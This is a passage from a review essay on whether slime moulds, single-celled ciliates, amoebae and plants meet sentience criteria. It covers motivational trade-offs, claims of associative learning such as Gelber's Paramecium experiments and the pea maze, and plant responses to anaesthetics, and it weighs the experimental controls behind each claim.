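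In Staddon's model, the cell stops bending because it has already bent several times, whereas in Jennings's description it stops because bending has not brought relief. An experiment with pairs of cells could distinguish the two. The beads would stop as soon as the first cell in each pair bent, and the second cell would receive beads at exactly the same times as the first, whatever it did. Bending would therefore reliably bring relief only to the first cell. If the first cell kept bending in later trials while the second moved on to contracting, *S. roeseli* would be sensitive to whether a reaction works.

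Such a result would bring the cell closer to what Crump and colleagues mean by flexibility. In their account, a flexible animal can respond to the same harmful stimulus in different ways and may try something else when a response fails. Individuals may also differ in the order of their responses. *S. roeseli* already fits much of this description, but Crump and colleagues' criteria require particular kinds of flexibility, such as weighing harm against reward. Dexter and colleagues suggest that the sequence of responses might stop a cell from leaving a rich hunting ground too soon. Tolerating more beads where food was plentiful would be a trade-off, but the experiment did not vary the food.

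### Slime moulds and food in the light

Experiments on *Physarum* varied the food. Light damages the nuclei of this slime mould and slows its growth, according to *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within-patch experience to decide when to leave*, so a lit patch of food both feeds and harms it.

Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, gave plasmodia a choice between a richer and a poorer food patch. When both patches were in the shade, every plasmodium chose the richer one, starved or not, however small the difference. When the richer patch was in the light, the plasmodia chose it only if it was much richer than the shaded one. Reid puts the threshold at a fivefold difference in food concentration.

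A cell that always avoided light, or always went to the richest food, could not behave like this. But if the experimenter changed only the food in the light, a cell might behave this way just by entering the light whenever that food was concentrated enough. The best way to exclude such a rule is to vary the harm and the benefit independently. Balasko and Cabanac did something like this with thirsty rats, varying both the sweetness of a drink and the temperature of the tunnel leading to it. They could then predict how much the rats would drink at combinations they had not yet tested.

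Nakagaki, Iima and colleagues (2007) let a *Physarum* plasmodium connect two food sources with a tube and lit part of the area between them. The tube took the shortest route when the whole area was dark, but under partial lighting it bent so that more of its length lay in the dark. According to Reid, brighter light produced a larger detour.

This is what one would expect if the tube minimised its total exposure, with each centimetre in the light counting for more than a centimetre in the dark. Suppose a centimetre in the light counts double. One food source lies in the dark, 1 centimetre from the edge of the lit area. The other lies in the light, 1 centimetre beyond the edge and 2 centimetres further along. A straight tube has 1.41 centimetres in each area, so its total exposure is 1.41 + 2 × 1.41 = 4.24. If the tube crosses the edge half a centimetre further along, it has 1.80 centimetres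 in the dark and 1.12 in the light, and its total exposure falls to 4.04 although it is longer. When the whole area is lit, every route has twice the exposure it would have in full darkness, so the straight one is best in both cases. Reid reports that the tubes took the same path in full light as in full darkness.

In another of Latty and Beekman's experiments, *Physarum* seemed not to value its options consistently. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* describes plasmodia that had no preference between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent oatmeal in bright light. When the researchers added a worse third option, Reid writes, the plasmodia came to prefer one of the original two. If each option had a fixed value, adding a worse one should not change how the others compare. Animals with brains make similar errors, so this result does not set *Physarum*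 apart from them.

These trade-offs probably have a fairly simple mechanism. Food speeds up the cell's contractions, and light, like other repellents, slows them. The cell can therefore move according to the net effect on its contractions, without first evaluating each option.

However, the parts of the cell affect one another. Reid describes an experiment in which Ray and colleagues stretched a single tube between two food sources and measured its contractions at 50 points. When the foods differed, changes near the rejected food helped predict later changes near the chosen one. Information transfer, a statistical measure of this predictive power, was four times as high when one food was five times as concentrated as the other. This suggests that distant parts of a cell can contribute to one outcome without a central organ, though it does not prove that the signals cause the choice.

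### Pea roots and variable soil

The best-known plant experiment tested a different kind of choice, between a steady and a variable supply of nutrients. In *Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (2016), Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided each pea plant's roots between two pots, one with each type of supply, and kept the average the same in both. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low.

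Risk sensitivity theory, which biologists developed to explain how animals forage, predicts this switch. As an invented example, suppose a plant needs 6 units of nutrients to survive. If the steady pot provides 4 and the variable pot provides 0 or 8 with equal chance, the plant will die if it relies on the steady pot but has an even chance of surviving if it relies on the variable one. If the steady pot provides 8 and the variable pot 4 or 12, the steady pot is enough to survive on, so the plant has no reason to gamble. Hagai Shemesh, one of the researchers, told Newsweek that a plant with surplus resources should not take risks, but one on the edge of survival might as well.

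The plants need not assess risk to behave this way. Dener and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effect may arise because root growth does not rise in proportion to nitrogen. Suppose that root growth is 0, 1 and 4 at nitrogen levels of 0, 1 and 2. A steady level of 1 then produces growth of 1, while alternating between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2. Suppose also that growth begins to level off in rich soil, reaching 7, 9 and 10 at nitrogen levels of 4, 5 and 6. A steady level of 5 then produces growth of 9, while alternating between 4 and 6 produces an average of 8.5. The roots would appear to seek risk in poor soil and avoid it in rich soil, even though each part of the root responded only to the nitrogen around it.

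Criterion 5, as worded, does not cover this experiment, because neither pot contained a harmful or threatening stimulus. Starvation is a threat in a broad sense, but if the risk of it counted as a noxious stimulus, almost any choice about food would qualify. The energy-starved *Mimosa* plants in Simon's study are a closer match, because they closed their leaflets less often, which shows a defence varying with another need. But a shortage of energy could weaken the closing response directly, without the plant weighing one need against the other.

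### What criterion 5 requires

To meet criterion 5, an animal must weigh harm against reward flexibly enough to indicate centralised processing. Crump and colleagues exclude behaviour that has a simpler explanation, such as one stimulus directly inhibiting a reflex. They therefore do not count sea anemones as meeting the criterion, because the mere presence of another anemone can suppress their reflexes.

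*Physarum* meets the behavioural half of the criterion, since it accepts a harm only when the benefit is large enough. It probably fails the criterion as a whole, because it has no centre and because food and light may simply push the same contractions in opposite directions. But this verdict depends on knowing how *Physarum* works, and someone who saw only its choices could easily conclude that it had a central system for comparing values. The evidence in crabs is not clearly better, since Crump and colleagues have only medium confidence that hermit crabs satisfy criterion 5 and low confidence that true crabs do.

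In a commentary on the criteria, Irvine (2022) considers motivational trade-offs strong evidence of sentience on their own. Birch, who helped write the original criteria, and Brown disagree in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025). They still regard trade-offs as useful evidence, but think the strength of that evidence depends on the mechanism behind them.

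Brown and Birch's main test case is the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The worm will cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose to reach a smell that usually means food. It is more likely to cross if the smell is stronger, the barrier is weaker, or it has not eaten for a few hours. In some cases the choice needs only three neurons, two of which are sensory neurons that send opposing signals to the third. Brown and Birch conclude that competition between reflexes can produce a trade-off without any internal representation of the harm or the food. They do not think the worm's behaviour proves that trade-offs are worthless as a marker, since nobody can be sure that the worm feels nothing.

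They also exclude fixed decision rules, which evolution can shape to balance benefits against drawbacks without the animal weighing them itself. Some parasitic wasps, for example, leave a patch of hosts with a probability that depends on how many they have found there. *Physarum* seems to use similar rules. In an experiment that Reid describes, it stayed longer in a patch if it had recently found good food or if the patch was dark. A related slime mould, *Didymium bahiense*, also stayed longer after finding food, but light did not affect how long it stayed.

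The bumblebee experiments of Gibbons and colleagues provide an example of stronger evidence. Bees could land on an unpleasantly hot feeder or one at room temperature. They mostly avoided the hot feeder when the sugar was equally good, but accepted it when its sugar was much sweeter. They had to choose before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar, so they must have relied on memory. In a follow-up, ten bees showed the same pattern of choices even when the feeders were empty.

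Brown and Birch list several features that would make a trade-off better evidence of sentience. The trade-offs so far found in rats, fish, hermit crabs and bees have some of these features, and those in nematodes have none. The same list can be applied to *Physarum*:

| Feature of the trade-off | Evidence in *Physarum* |
|---|---|
| It links good and bad to a representation of things in the world | None; contact with light and food chemicals may be enough |
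| It combines several senses, or information from different times | Partial; light, food and recent meals all affect behaviour |
| It interacts with attention and memory | Recent food affects how long the cell stays, but no test of remembered harm |
| A fast, central process takes over as the harm grows | None; the cell has no centre and moves only centimetres an hour |

The partial credit in the second row is generous, because the nematode also combines several signals and Brown and Birch give it none.

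Even a trade-off with all these features would be incomplete evidence of sentience. Brown and Birch point out that researchers do not know whether people need conscious experience to make trade-offs, and that pain can make careful choices harder. Pain distracts people from simple tasks, such as telling high tones from low ones, and leads them to take more risks to end it. An organism that smoothly balances harm against benefit may therefore not be behaving much like a person in pain.

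A version of the bee experiment would be a stricter test for *Physarum*. An experimenter could let a plasmodium crawl repeatedly down a forked track, with rich food under bright light at the end of one arm and poor food in the dark at the end of the other. A different harmless chemical would mark each arm. Each trial would need a fresh track, because *Physarum* avoids the slime it has left behind. In the final trial, both arms would be dark and empty except for the chemical markers. If plasmodia still chose the arm with the marker that had accompanied the better balance of food and light, they would have to be using what they had learned about the markers, because there would be no food or light to respond to.

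## Associative learning in single cells and plants

Linking a chemical marker with food or light would be associative learning. Reid told The Transmitter, in *Cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn*, that *Physarum* has yet to show convincing signs of it. Other researchers have reported associative learning in ciliates, amoebae and pea plants. These reports matter more to the debate about sentience than reports of habituation do, because associative learning is one of Birch and colleagues' eight criteria for sentience.

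Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a 2008 experiment that is the closest *Physarum* has come to showing associative learning. After three regularly timed puffs of cold, dry air, the slime mould slowed down when the next puff was due. This is evidence of timing, but not of a link between two different stimuli. A cell whose chemistry already runs in cycles might do this by synchronising those cycles with the puffs.

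### Pairing and its controls

Pavlovian conditioning, the best-known form of associative learning, pairs two stimuli. Ivan Pavlov's dogs salivated at food from the start, and after hearing a sound before their meals they salivated at the sound alone. *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* explains that in operant conditioning an animal instead links its own behaviour, such as pressing a lever, with a result, such as food.

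The oldest claims about single cells were closer to operant conditioning. From 1911 onwards, experimenters put *Paramecium*, a free-swimming ciliate, into narrow glass tubes and found that it turned round or escaped faster with practice. In 1994 Hinkle and Wood tried the escape task with *Stentor*. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) report in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* that the cells swam downwards more and more often even when the exit was at the top. This change did not come from learning which way led out.

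Pavlovian experiments can mislead in a similar way. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* describes one in which *Stentor* received light and an electric shock together, and afterwards contracted in response to light. The experimenter concluded that the cells had linked the two. But repeated shocks might make a cell more likely to contract in response to any stimulus. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 cells contract in response to light before training and 60 do so afterwards. If 55 of another 100 cells do so after shocks alone, the pairing accounts for only five of the 50 additional responses. The rest are due to pseudoconditioning, a change that looks like associative learning but occurs even when the stimuli are not paired, often because of sensitisation. The *Stentor* experiment had no group that received only shocks, so its result could be due entirely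 to pseudoconditioning.

Groups that receive only one stimulus show the effect of that stimulus alone. A stricter control gives both stimuli, as often as in the trained group, but at separate times. The psychologist Robert Rescorla pointed out in 1967 that this comparison may also be unfair, because an animal could learn that the light means no shock is coming. It might then respond to the light less than an untrained animal would, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Rescorla recommended timing the two stimuli independently and at random, so that they sometimes coincide but neither predicts the other. Experimenters can also give each subject two signals and follow only one with the shock. A subject that has merely become more reactive in general should respond more to both signals.

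The person scoring the behaviour should not know how each subject was trained. Deciding whether a cell has contracted or a seedling has turned often requires judgement, and an observer who hopes for a result may see one that isn't there.

### Gelber's baited wire

Beatrice Gelber began training *Paramecium aurelia* as a graduate student in psychology at Indiana University and published the first results in 1952. She repeatedly lowered a platinum wire into a small pool of cells for 15 seconds at a time, coating it on every third trial with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After training, more cells clung to a clean wire than before, and more than in an untrained group. In a second experiment, cells exposed only to the bare wire showed no such change.

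The bare-wire group shows that the bacteria mattered, but not that the cells had linked them with the wire. The psychologist Donald Jensen argued that a baited wire, unlike a bare one, leaves food behind, and that the cells were responding to the leftovers. He found many bacteria near the wire after training but not farther away. Adding bacteria to a culture also made *Paramecium* attach to the bottom of the slide, which suggested that bacteria, or the carbon dioxide they release, make the cells cling to surfaces in general.

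Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the slide between trials, and Jensen answered that her stirring was too weak to disperse the bacteria. Gelber also objected that Jensen had used bacterial concentrations several orders of magnitude higher than hers, and had put the bacteria in distilled water instead of culture fluid. In a further test by Gelber, a wire with food attracted more trained cells than food alone. This is only modest support for learning, since a wire also gives cells something to cling to.

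Gelber had earlier found that trained cells did not approach the wire in the dark. This is harder for Jensen to explain, because leftover bacteria should attract cells with or without light. *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* suggests that the cells may instead have been detecting the wire by its shadow or reflection.

Katz and Deterline then repeated the experiment and got the same increase. But when they stirred the culture vigorously after the last training trial and tested the cells again, the response disappeared. They concluded that stirring had dispersed the bacteria that were attracting the cells.

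Gershman and colleagues, who want to restore Gelber's reputation, interpret the stirring differently. An animal that has learned to expect food at a signal responds less if food also becomes common without the signal, because the signal no longer predicts food. Psychologists call this contingency degradation. On this account, stirring spread food throughout the culture, so the wire no longer predicted food. Gershman and colleagues also quote the psychologist James McConnell, who joked that a well-trained rat might also refuse to run a maze just after being shaken.

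McConnell's objection was reasonable, since Katz and Deterline did not test how vigorous stirring affects *Paramecium* in general. The argument from contingency degradation is weaker. It assumes that stirring spread bacteria from around the wire through the rest of the culture, so there must have been bacteria there, as Jensen had claimed. The cells would also have had to unlearn the link in the short time between the stirring and the test, whereas animals usually need repeated experience of food without the signal.

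Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber "convincingly demonstrated Pavlovian conditioning". *Macromolecular networks* disagrees and considers leftover bacteria the likely cause. The darkness test leaves Gelber's interpretation possible, but neither side ran a fluid exchange, which would have distinguished the two explanations. This experiment would place trained cells in fluid from an untrained culture and untrained cells in fluid from a trained one. The trained cells would still cling to a clean wire if they had learned, whereas the untrained cells would cling to it if leftover bacteria were responsible.

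Gelber's later work has the same weakness. She found that the response lasted at least three hours after widely spaced training but not after trials in quick succession. In other experiments, it lasted up to 12 hours. Animals from bees to humans also remember better after spaced training. However, spaced training takes longer, which gives any leftover bacteria more time to multiply.

### A vibration before a shock

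In *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) avoided the problem of leftover food by using vibration and electric shock. They drew a single *Paramecium caudatum* into a glass tube a centimetre long, plugged both ends with electrodes and mounted the tube on a loudspeaker. The speaker vibrated for four seconds, and the cell received a shock for the last two.

A shock makes *Paramecium* jerk backwards and spin, but the vibration alone rarely did so in untrained cells. Hennessey and colleagues therefore counted jerks and spins during the first two seconds of vibration, before the shock began. Among the first 40 cells, these early responses became more common over ten trials and levelled off at about 40 per cent.

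The researchers measured learning in a single cell by whether its responses increased during training, rather than by how many there were. They gave the ten trials weights from −9 to 9 in steps of two, added the weights of the trials in which the cell responded, and divided the total by 18.2, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A cell that responds every time scores 0 because the weights cancel out, and a cell that never responds also scores 0. The highest possible score, 1.38, goes to a cell that responds only to the last five vibrations.

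In the main comparison, ten cells received the vibration and shock together and ten received them apart. The paired cells averaged 0.70 and the unpaired cells −0.11. Sensitisation is a poor explanation for this difference. Each vibration began 16 seconds after the previous shock ended in the paired group, but only seven seconds after in the unpaired group. If the shocks had only made the cells temporarily more responsive, the unpaired cells should have responded more.

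Rescorla's objection was that unpaired cells might have learned that the vibration meant safety. Hennessey and colleagues tested this by giving another ten cells unpaired stimuli and then paired ones. These cells learned to respond once the pairing began, averaging 0.39, although a learned safety signal should have hindered this. Their score was lower, so a small effect of this kind is possible, but the researchers also ran the control that Rescorla recommended. Fifteen cells received paired stimuli and 15 received the same number of vibrations and shocks at independent, random times. The paired cells responded to the vibration far more often, both in training and later, when the shocks had stopped.

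The best evidence comes from 20 cells that each received two vibrations in turn, one at 300 hertz and one at 500. A shock accompanied only the lower frequency for half the cells and only the higher for the other half. Responses rose to the frequency paired with the shock (0.36) but not to the unpaired one (0.005). The timing again counts against sensitisation, because the unpaired vibration always came sooner after a shock than the paired one did. The cells are also unlikely to have been still too stunned to respond to the unpaired vibration, since cells in the earlier experiment had responded well after a similar interval.

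Because the two frequencies alternated, the cells might have kept track of the order instead of telling the frequencies apart. Hennessey and colleagues think this unlikely, because the cells in the earlier experiment had shown no sign of having learned when they were safe. Either ability would depend on how the stimuli were arranged, so neither would be pseudoconditioning.

The response also faded when the vibration came without shocks, and returned when the pairing resumed, so training had not permanently damaged the cells. After 24 hours in storage, trained cells responded earlier in a new round of training than untrained cells stored for the same time. That comparison involved only five cells in each group (p < 0.05), and several other groups had only ten. One experimenter scored the cells live. A second scoring from videotape agreed, but the paper doesn't say whether the second scorer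 knew which cells had received paired stimuli.

*Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* says this experiment did not rule out sensitisation or pseudoconditioning. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment's own paper, which reports three kinds of control for those explanations. The better reason for caution is that the case depends heavily on one laboratory's work. Gershman and colleagues call the results of experiments with shock or heat inconsistent, and say that chemical changes in the water might explain some of them.

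Old conditioning results can also fail to replicate in animals with neurons. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* (2026) tested historical and modern ways of pairing light with shock, and also pairings with ultraviolet light, which should suit the worms better. In one test of 18 worms, responses did not increase over five blocks of training (the average change was −0.07 responses per block, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.22 to 0.08). The flatworm result has no direct bearing on *Paramecium*, but it is a reason to repeat the 1979 experiments with automatic scoring and many more cells.

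### Amoebae in an electric field

In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente and colleagues reported conditioning in *Amoeba proteus*, a single cell that crawls by pushing out parts of its body. They paired an electric field with a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that attracts amoebae as a sign of food. Afterwards the cells showed a pattern of movement that lasted 44 minutes on average. A related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*, behaved similarly.

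*Amoeba proteus* normally crawls towards the negative electrode in an electric field. The field is therefore not a neutral stimulus like Pavlov's sound, and training has to change an existing response instead of creating a new one. This can make the test clear. If the peptide comes from the positive electrode's side during training, an amoeba that has linked it with the field should later crawl that way when the field is on, even without the peptide.

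The electric field and the peptide both steer the cell without any training, which makes learning hard to demonstrate. A crawling amoeba also has a front and a back, and it may keep moving in the same direction for a while after the attractant is gone. To show that the cell has linked the field with the peptide, experimenters need to compare it with amoebae that received only the field, only the peptide, or both at separate times. Reversing the field between training and test would also help. An amoeba that was only continuing on its course would keep crawling in the same direction, while one that had learned to head for the positive electrode would turn round.

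De la Fuente and colleagues sensibly say only that the pattern is "consistent with" associative conditioning. Finding it in a second species makes it less likely to be an accident of one cell culture, but doesn't rule out an explanation that would apply to any crawling cell.

### Weak and strong taps on *Stentor*

The newest claim comes from Gershman's own group at Harvard, in a 2026 bioRxiv preprint by Doan, Theroux, Ramdas and Gershman, *Associative learning in the protozoan Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor, a device tapped dishes that held a few dozen anchored cells. Each trial paired a weak tap, which made few cells contract, with a strong tap one second later. The trials came every 45 seconds to give contracted cells time to stretch out again.

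Over the first ten trials, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, before the strong one arrived. This response gradually declined with further trials. Gershman told Refractor that the result was surprising because nobody had previously found evidence of associative learning in this species, and that it suggests single cells "can implement non-trivial learning algorithms".

A cell could show the early rise either because it had learned that a weak tap predicts a strong one or because the strong taps had sensitised it. Refractor mentions no group that received the two taps unpaired, and no group that received only strong taps before a test with a weak one. Based on Refractor's description of the experiment, sensitisation could still explain the early rise.

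The later decline makes sensitisation more plausible, if anything. In 1970 the psychologists Philip Groves and Richard Thompson proposed that a repeated stimulus sets off both sensitisation, which builds up quickly, and habituation, which builds up more slowly and works against it, so the response rises before it falls. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weak tap makes 30 per cent of cells contract at first. Sensitisation can add up to 30 percentage points, and each trial closes half the remaining gap to that limit. Habituation can subtract up to 40 points, but each trial closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap. After five trials, 50 per cent of the cells contract at the weak tap. After 40 trials, only 25 per cent do. This calculation doesn't assume that the weak tap comes before the strong one.

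If the cells learned to associate the two taps, their declining response to the weak tap needs explaining, because the weak tap still predicts the strong tap perfectly. The cells may also habituate to the strong tap, so that anticipating it is no longer useful, although very strong taps hardly habituate *Stentor* at all. The experimenters could test this explanation by checking whether responses to the strong tap fell before responses to the weak tap did.

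Sensitisation is harder to exclude here than in the *Paramecium* experiments because both taps are mechanical and probably act on the same receptors. Anything that made those receptors more sensitive would raise the response to weak taps. A good control would give a second dish the same taps with different spacing. The cycle would need to be longer than 45 seconds, since a weak tap halfway between two strong ones would otherwise reach cells that were still partly contracted. With a strong tap every two minutes, one dish could receive the weak tap a second before the strong one, and the other a minute before it. If only the first dish showed the early rise, the order and timing of the taps would matter, and general sensitisation would be a poor explanation.

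### Peas in a Y-shaped maze

Experimenters have tried to condition plants since the 1960s. Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, writes that most of the early attempts failed, and that those reporting success lacked the controls to exclude other explanations. The most convincing claim came in 2016 from a team led by Monica Gagliano, who also ran the *Mimosa* experiment. Because plants are slow, the team used stimuli that lasted an hour or more and trained the plants for three days.

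Each pea seedling grew in the dark at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube. Both arms could hold a fan and a blue light. Peas grow towards light but, in a preliminary test, showed no preference for growing towards or away from a fan. In each training session, the fan blew alone for an hour, the fan and light were on together for half an hour, and the light stayed on alone for another half hour. The plants had three sessions a day, with the light switching between the arms in a set pattern. For some plants the fan was always in the same arm as the light, and for others it was always in the opposite arm.

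On the fourth day, when the seedlings were tall enough to enter one of the arms, the lights stayed off. Plants left without a fan all grew into the arm that had last been lit. For the other plants, the researchers placed the fan so that it would predict light in the arm opposite the one last lit. Plants that had learned to associate the fan with light should grow towards it, and those that had learned to associate it with the unlit arm should grow away from it.

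About two thirds of the plants grew in the direction this predicts. The published significance levels correspond to 8 of 13 plants in the group that had the fan and light together and 9 of 13 in the group that had them apart, compared with none of the 19 control plants. Simple attraction to moving air can't explain this, because one group mostly grew towards the fan and the other mostly away from it.

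However, the fan might have disrupted whatever was directing the plants towards the last light, and left them to grow at random. Markel calls this possibility "fan-induced amnesia". It fits the results well, because if each of the 26 plants had grown into an arm at random, 17 or more would have gone the predicted way about 8 per cent of the time. The very low p-values (0.0027 and 0.0017) come from comparing the trained plants with controls that all grew towards the last light. They show that the fan changed where the plants grew, but not that the plants had learned where the light would be.

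The design needed a group trained with the moving light but no fan, then exposed to a fan for the first time on the test day. If those plants also grew at random, the fan itself would be the cause. A group given the fan and light at unrelated times would have been better still, because it would have had as much exposure to the fan as the others.

Markel repeated the experiment with more plants. The comparison for fan and light together had 121 plants, up from 23 in the original study, and the comparison for fan and light apart had 82, up from 22. In the original study, the two experimenters also scored the plants. In Markel's, an observer who had no other part in the experiment scored them after Markel had taken the fans and lights off the mazes, arranged the plants in random order and left the room. A plant counted as choosing an arm if it had grown more than 5 millimetres into it and not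 at all into the other.

Trained plants and controls did not differ significantly in either comparison (p = 0.34 and p = 0.39). But the controls showed only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light, whereas in 2016 they had all done so. A separate group trained with the moving light alone did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.59).

This makes the failure to replicate less decisive than the size of the study suggests. The test depends on plants having a strong tendency to grow towards the last light, which the fan must counteract, and in Markel's plants that tendency was weak. If 40 per cent of controls grew away from the last light and 65 per cent of trained plants did, as in the original, Markel's larger comparison would detect the difference about three times in four, and the smaller one little more than half the time. Markel also added groups exposed to a fan only on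 the test day, to look for fan-induced amnesia. These groups could not show whether the fan disrupted memory, because the plants grew in random directions even without it.

Markel used Green Arrow peas because the original variety, Massey Gem, was unavailable, and could not match the exact models of lamp and fan. The two varieties are closely related and seem unlikely to differ in learning, but they could more plausibly differ in how strongly they grow towards light, which Markel accepts could have affected the results. Markel also excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they had grown too fast or too slowly.

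Gagliano's team replied in the same journal later in 2020, attributing the different result to differences between the two protocols, and Markel published a response. The protocols do matter, given how the control plants behaved, but if small changes in lamps or seeds can abolish the growth towards the last light, the original result needs to be replicated under the original conditions before it can support a claim about plants in general. Markel knew of no successful replication, including by the original laboratory. The pea finding remains unconfirmed and has a plausible alternative explanation. Markel's result lowers confidence in it but does not show that peas cannot learn.

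### The cases in order of control

The table puts the experiments with the strongest controls first.

| Experiment | Best control | Main explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| *Paramecium*, vibration and shock | Random timing; two frequencies, only one with shock | Chance or scoring bias in small groups |
| *Paramecium*, baited wire | Bare wire; test in the dark | Bacteria left in the water |
| *Amoeba*, electric field and peptide | Similar result in a second species | Lasting effects of stimuli that both steer the cell |
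| Peas, fan and light | Fan and light together in one group, apart in another | Random growth caused by the fan |
| *Stentor*, weak and strong taps | None that Refractor describes | Sensitisation |

The order of the middle three is debatable. Gelber's effect appeared again in a critic's laboratory, although stirring abolished it, whereas Markel did not find the pea effect. But the pea experiment might rank second on design alone, because reversing the position of the fan rules out more alternative explanations than using a bare wire does.

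Only the vibration experiment, which paired a neutral stimulus with a harmful one, comes close to meeting the learning criterion of Birch and colleagues. *Paramecium* may meet it, but we can't yet say so with high confidence.

### Simple and open-ended association

Even if the result in *Paramecium* were secure, it would show only a modest kind of learning. *Molecular circuits* argues that chemical reactions inside a cell can in principle do what a network of neurons does, so associative learning need not require a nervous system. A very small circuit would be enough to produce the result of the vibration experiment. Suppose that vibration briefly produces molecule A, and shock produces molecule B, which triggers the jerk. When A and B are present together, they form M, which lasts for hours and allows A to trigger the jerk too. Before training, vibration has no visible effect. After several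 pairings, there is enough M for vibration alone to make the cell jerk. If the stimuli come far apart, A is gone before B appears, and no M forms.

This circuit can learn one association, between two stimuli that already have their own molecules. The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary theorist Eva Jablonka tie consciousness to a much broader ability, which they call unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli, such as a colour and a smell that signal food only when they occur together. It can also link events separated in time, use one learned association as the basis for another, and change its behaviour when the value of a reward changes.

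None of the experiments on cells or plants tested for learning about combinations of stimuli, for building one association on another, or for responses to changes in the value of a reward. They also didn't test for blocking, which *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, a paper on models of conditioning, lists as a standard conditioning effect. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound later played with the light, because the light already predicts the food.

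Learning across a gap between stimuli is the only item with a possible example, the *Stentor* experiment. In the vibration and pea experiments the two stimuli overlapped, so the organism did not have to retain anything between them, but the weak tap on *Stentor* ended before the strong one came. If an unpaired control shows that the cells learned the association, they will have done so across a gap of most of a second. An electrical or chemical after-effect of the first tap might last that long without any more elaborate memory.

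## Anaesthetics and painkillers in organisms without neurons

Two of Birch and colleagues' eight criteria concern drugs. Criterion 4 covers drugs that change an animal's response to harm, and criterion 8 covers injured animals that seek out a painkiller. Several anaesthetics that doctors use on people also affect plants and slime moulds, and some plant scientists treat this as a sign that plants are conscious.

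### Three kinds of result

If a dog limps on an injured leg but walks normally after a dose of painkiller, pain probably caused the limp, because the drug has not healed the leg. A heavy sedative would also end the limp, by making the dog lie down, but that would not be evidence that the dog had been in pain.

The least informative result of a drug experiment is that the drug stops an organism from moving. A more informative result is that the drug reduces the response to harm but leaves other behaviour intact, as with the dog. Even this doesn't prove pain, since a local anaesthetic would presumably stop a severed octopus arm from withdrawing from acid. The most informative result is that an injured organism seeks out the drug and an uninjured one does not, because the drug then seems to relieve something the injured organism is motivated to escape.

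The type of drug matters too. *Anesthetics and plants* (Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson, 2020) distinguishes general anaesthetics, which alter consciousness, from local anaesthetics, which block sodium channels in sensory nerve endings. Pure painkillers act on the nociceptive system without affecting consciousness. Most experiments on plants have used general anaesthetics, the least selective of the three.

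### Plants under ether

In *On the Action of Chloroform on the Sensitive Plant (Mimosa Pudica)* (1848), Marcet reported that a drop or two of chloroform on a leaf stalk made the stalk droop and its leaflets close pair by pair, and that nearby leaves followed. When the leaves reopened, they barely responded to touch, and they took some hours to recover. Thirty years later, the French physiologist Claude Bernard immobilised Mimosa with ether vapour and concluded that everything alive can be anaesthetised.

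Ken Yokawa, František Baluška and colleagues extended Bernard's work in 2018. According to ZME Science, they enclosed some plants in chambers with ether or xenon, and gave others lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, through the roots. ScienceAlert reports that under ether, Mimosa leaves stopped closing when touched and took seven hours to recover, while Venus flytraps stopped snapping shut but recovered in 15 minutes. According to Scientific American's *Plants, Like People, Succumb to Anesthesia*, lidocaine paralysed Mimosa about five hours after the researchers applied it. IFLScience's *Scientists Discover That Plants Respond To Anesthetics Too* (2017) adds that 15 per cent ether stopped all movement in the Cape sundew, a carnivorous plant with sticky tentacles, until the researchers removed the ether.

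Electrode recordings showed that the flytraps' action potentials disappeared under ether and returned afterwards. *Anesthetics, Anesthesia and Plants* (Yokawa, Kagenishi and Baluška, 2019), a summary of the work, reports that anaesthetics also kept seeds dormant, reduced chlorophyll production and disrupted membrane trafficking inside root cells.

The team attributed the immobility to the loss of action potentials and proposed plants as a test system for human anaesthetics. According to The New York Review of Books, Baluška goes much further and believes that plants feel pain and are conscious, because he reasons that anaesthetics could not otherwise make them unconscious. Quartz's *A debate over plant consciousness is forcing us to confront the limitations* describes the same reasoning in newspaper coverage of the experiment.

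### Immobility and loss of consciousness

The argument that ether makes plants unconscious assumes that they were conscious before. The experiment showed only that the plants stopped moving and signalling. Muscle relaxants can stop a surgical patient from moving while leaving the patient awake, which is why anaesthetists don't rely on them alone.

Draguhn and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. General anaesthetics alter ion channels in organisms from bacteria to people, and probably the fatty membranes around the channels. They also disrupt microtubules, part of the cell's internal skeleton, and inhibit a protein complex that mitochondria need to produce energy. Plant cells depend on all of these, so a strong enough dose should shut down much of their activity whether or not the plant feels anything. Draguhn and colleagues add that nobody would conclude a plant had been depressed because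 an antidepressant changed its chemistry.

Anaesthetics also affect things that are not alive. *A Comparative Study of Common Anesthetics Propofol, Sevoflurane, Isoflurane and Ketamine* (2025) notes that three of these drugs lower the temperature at which an artificial membrane changes from a gel to a fluid. Pavlovič (2024), in *Touch, light, wounding*, describes a 1984 experiment on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. The more potent an anaesthetic was in animals, the more strongly it acted on the purified enzyme. An old argument about trees that fold their leaves makes a similar comparison with leather, which shrinks near a fire though it is not alive.

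Baluška and Yokawa (2021) reply in *Anaesthetics and plants* that anaesthetics do seem to affect many proteins, but that this is no reason to exclude plants from research on how anaesthesia works. That is reasonable, since a plant may help to identify a drug's molecular targets without being conscious. They are cautious about awareness, writing that its loss "could also be hypothesised to occur for plants". This hypothesis needs separate evidence, because the plants would have stopped moving whether or not they had lost awareness.

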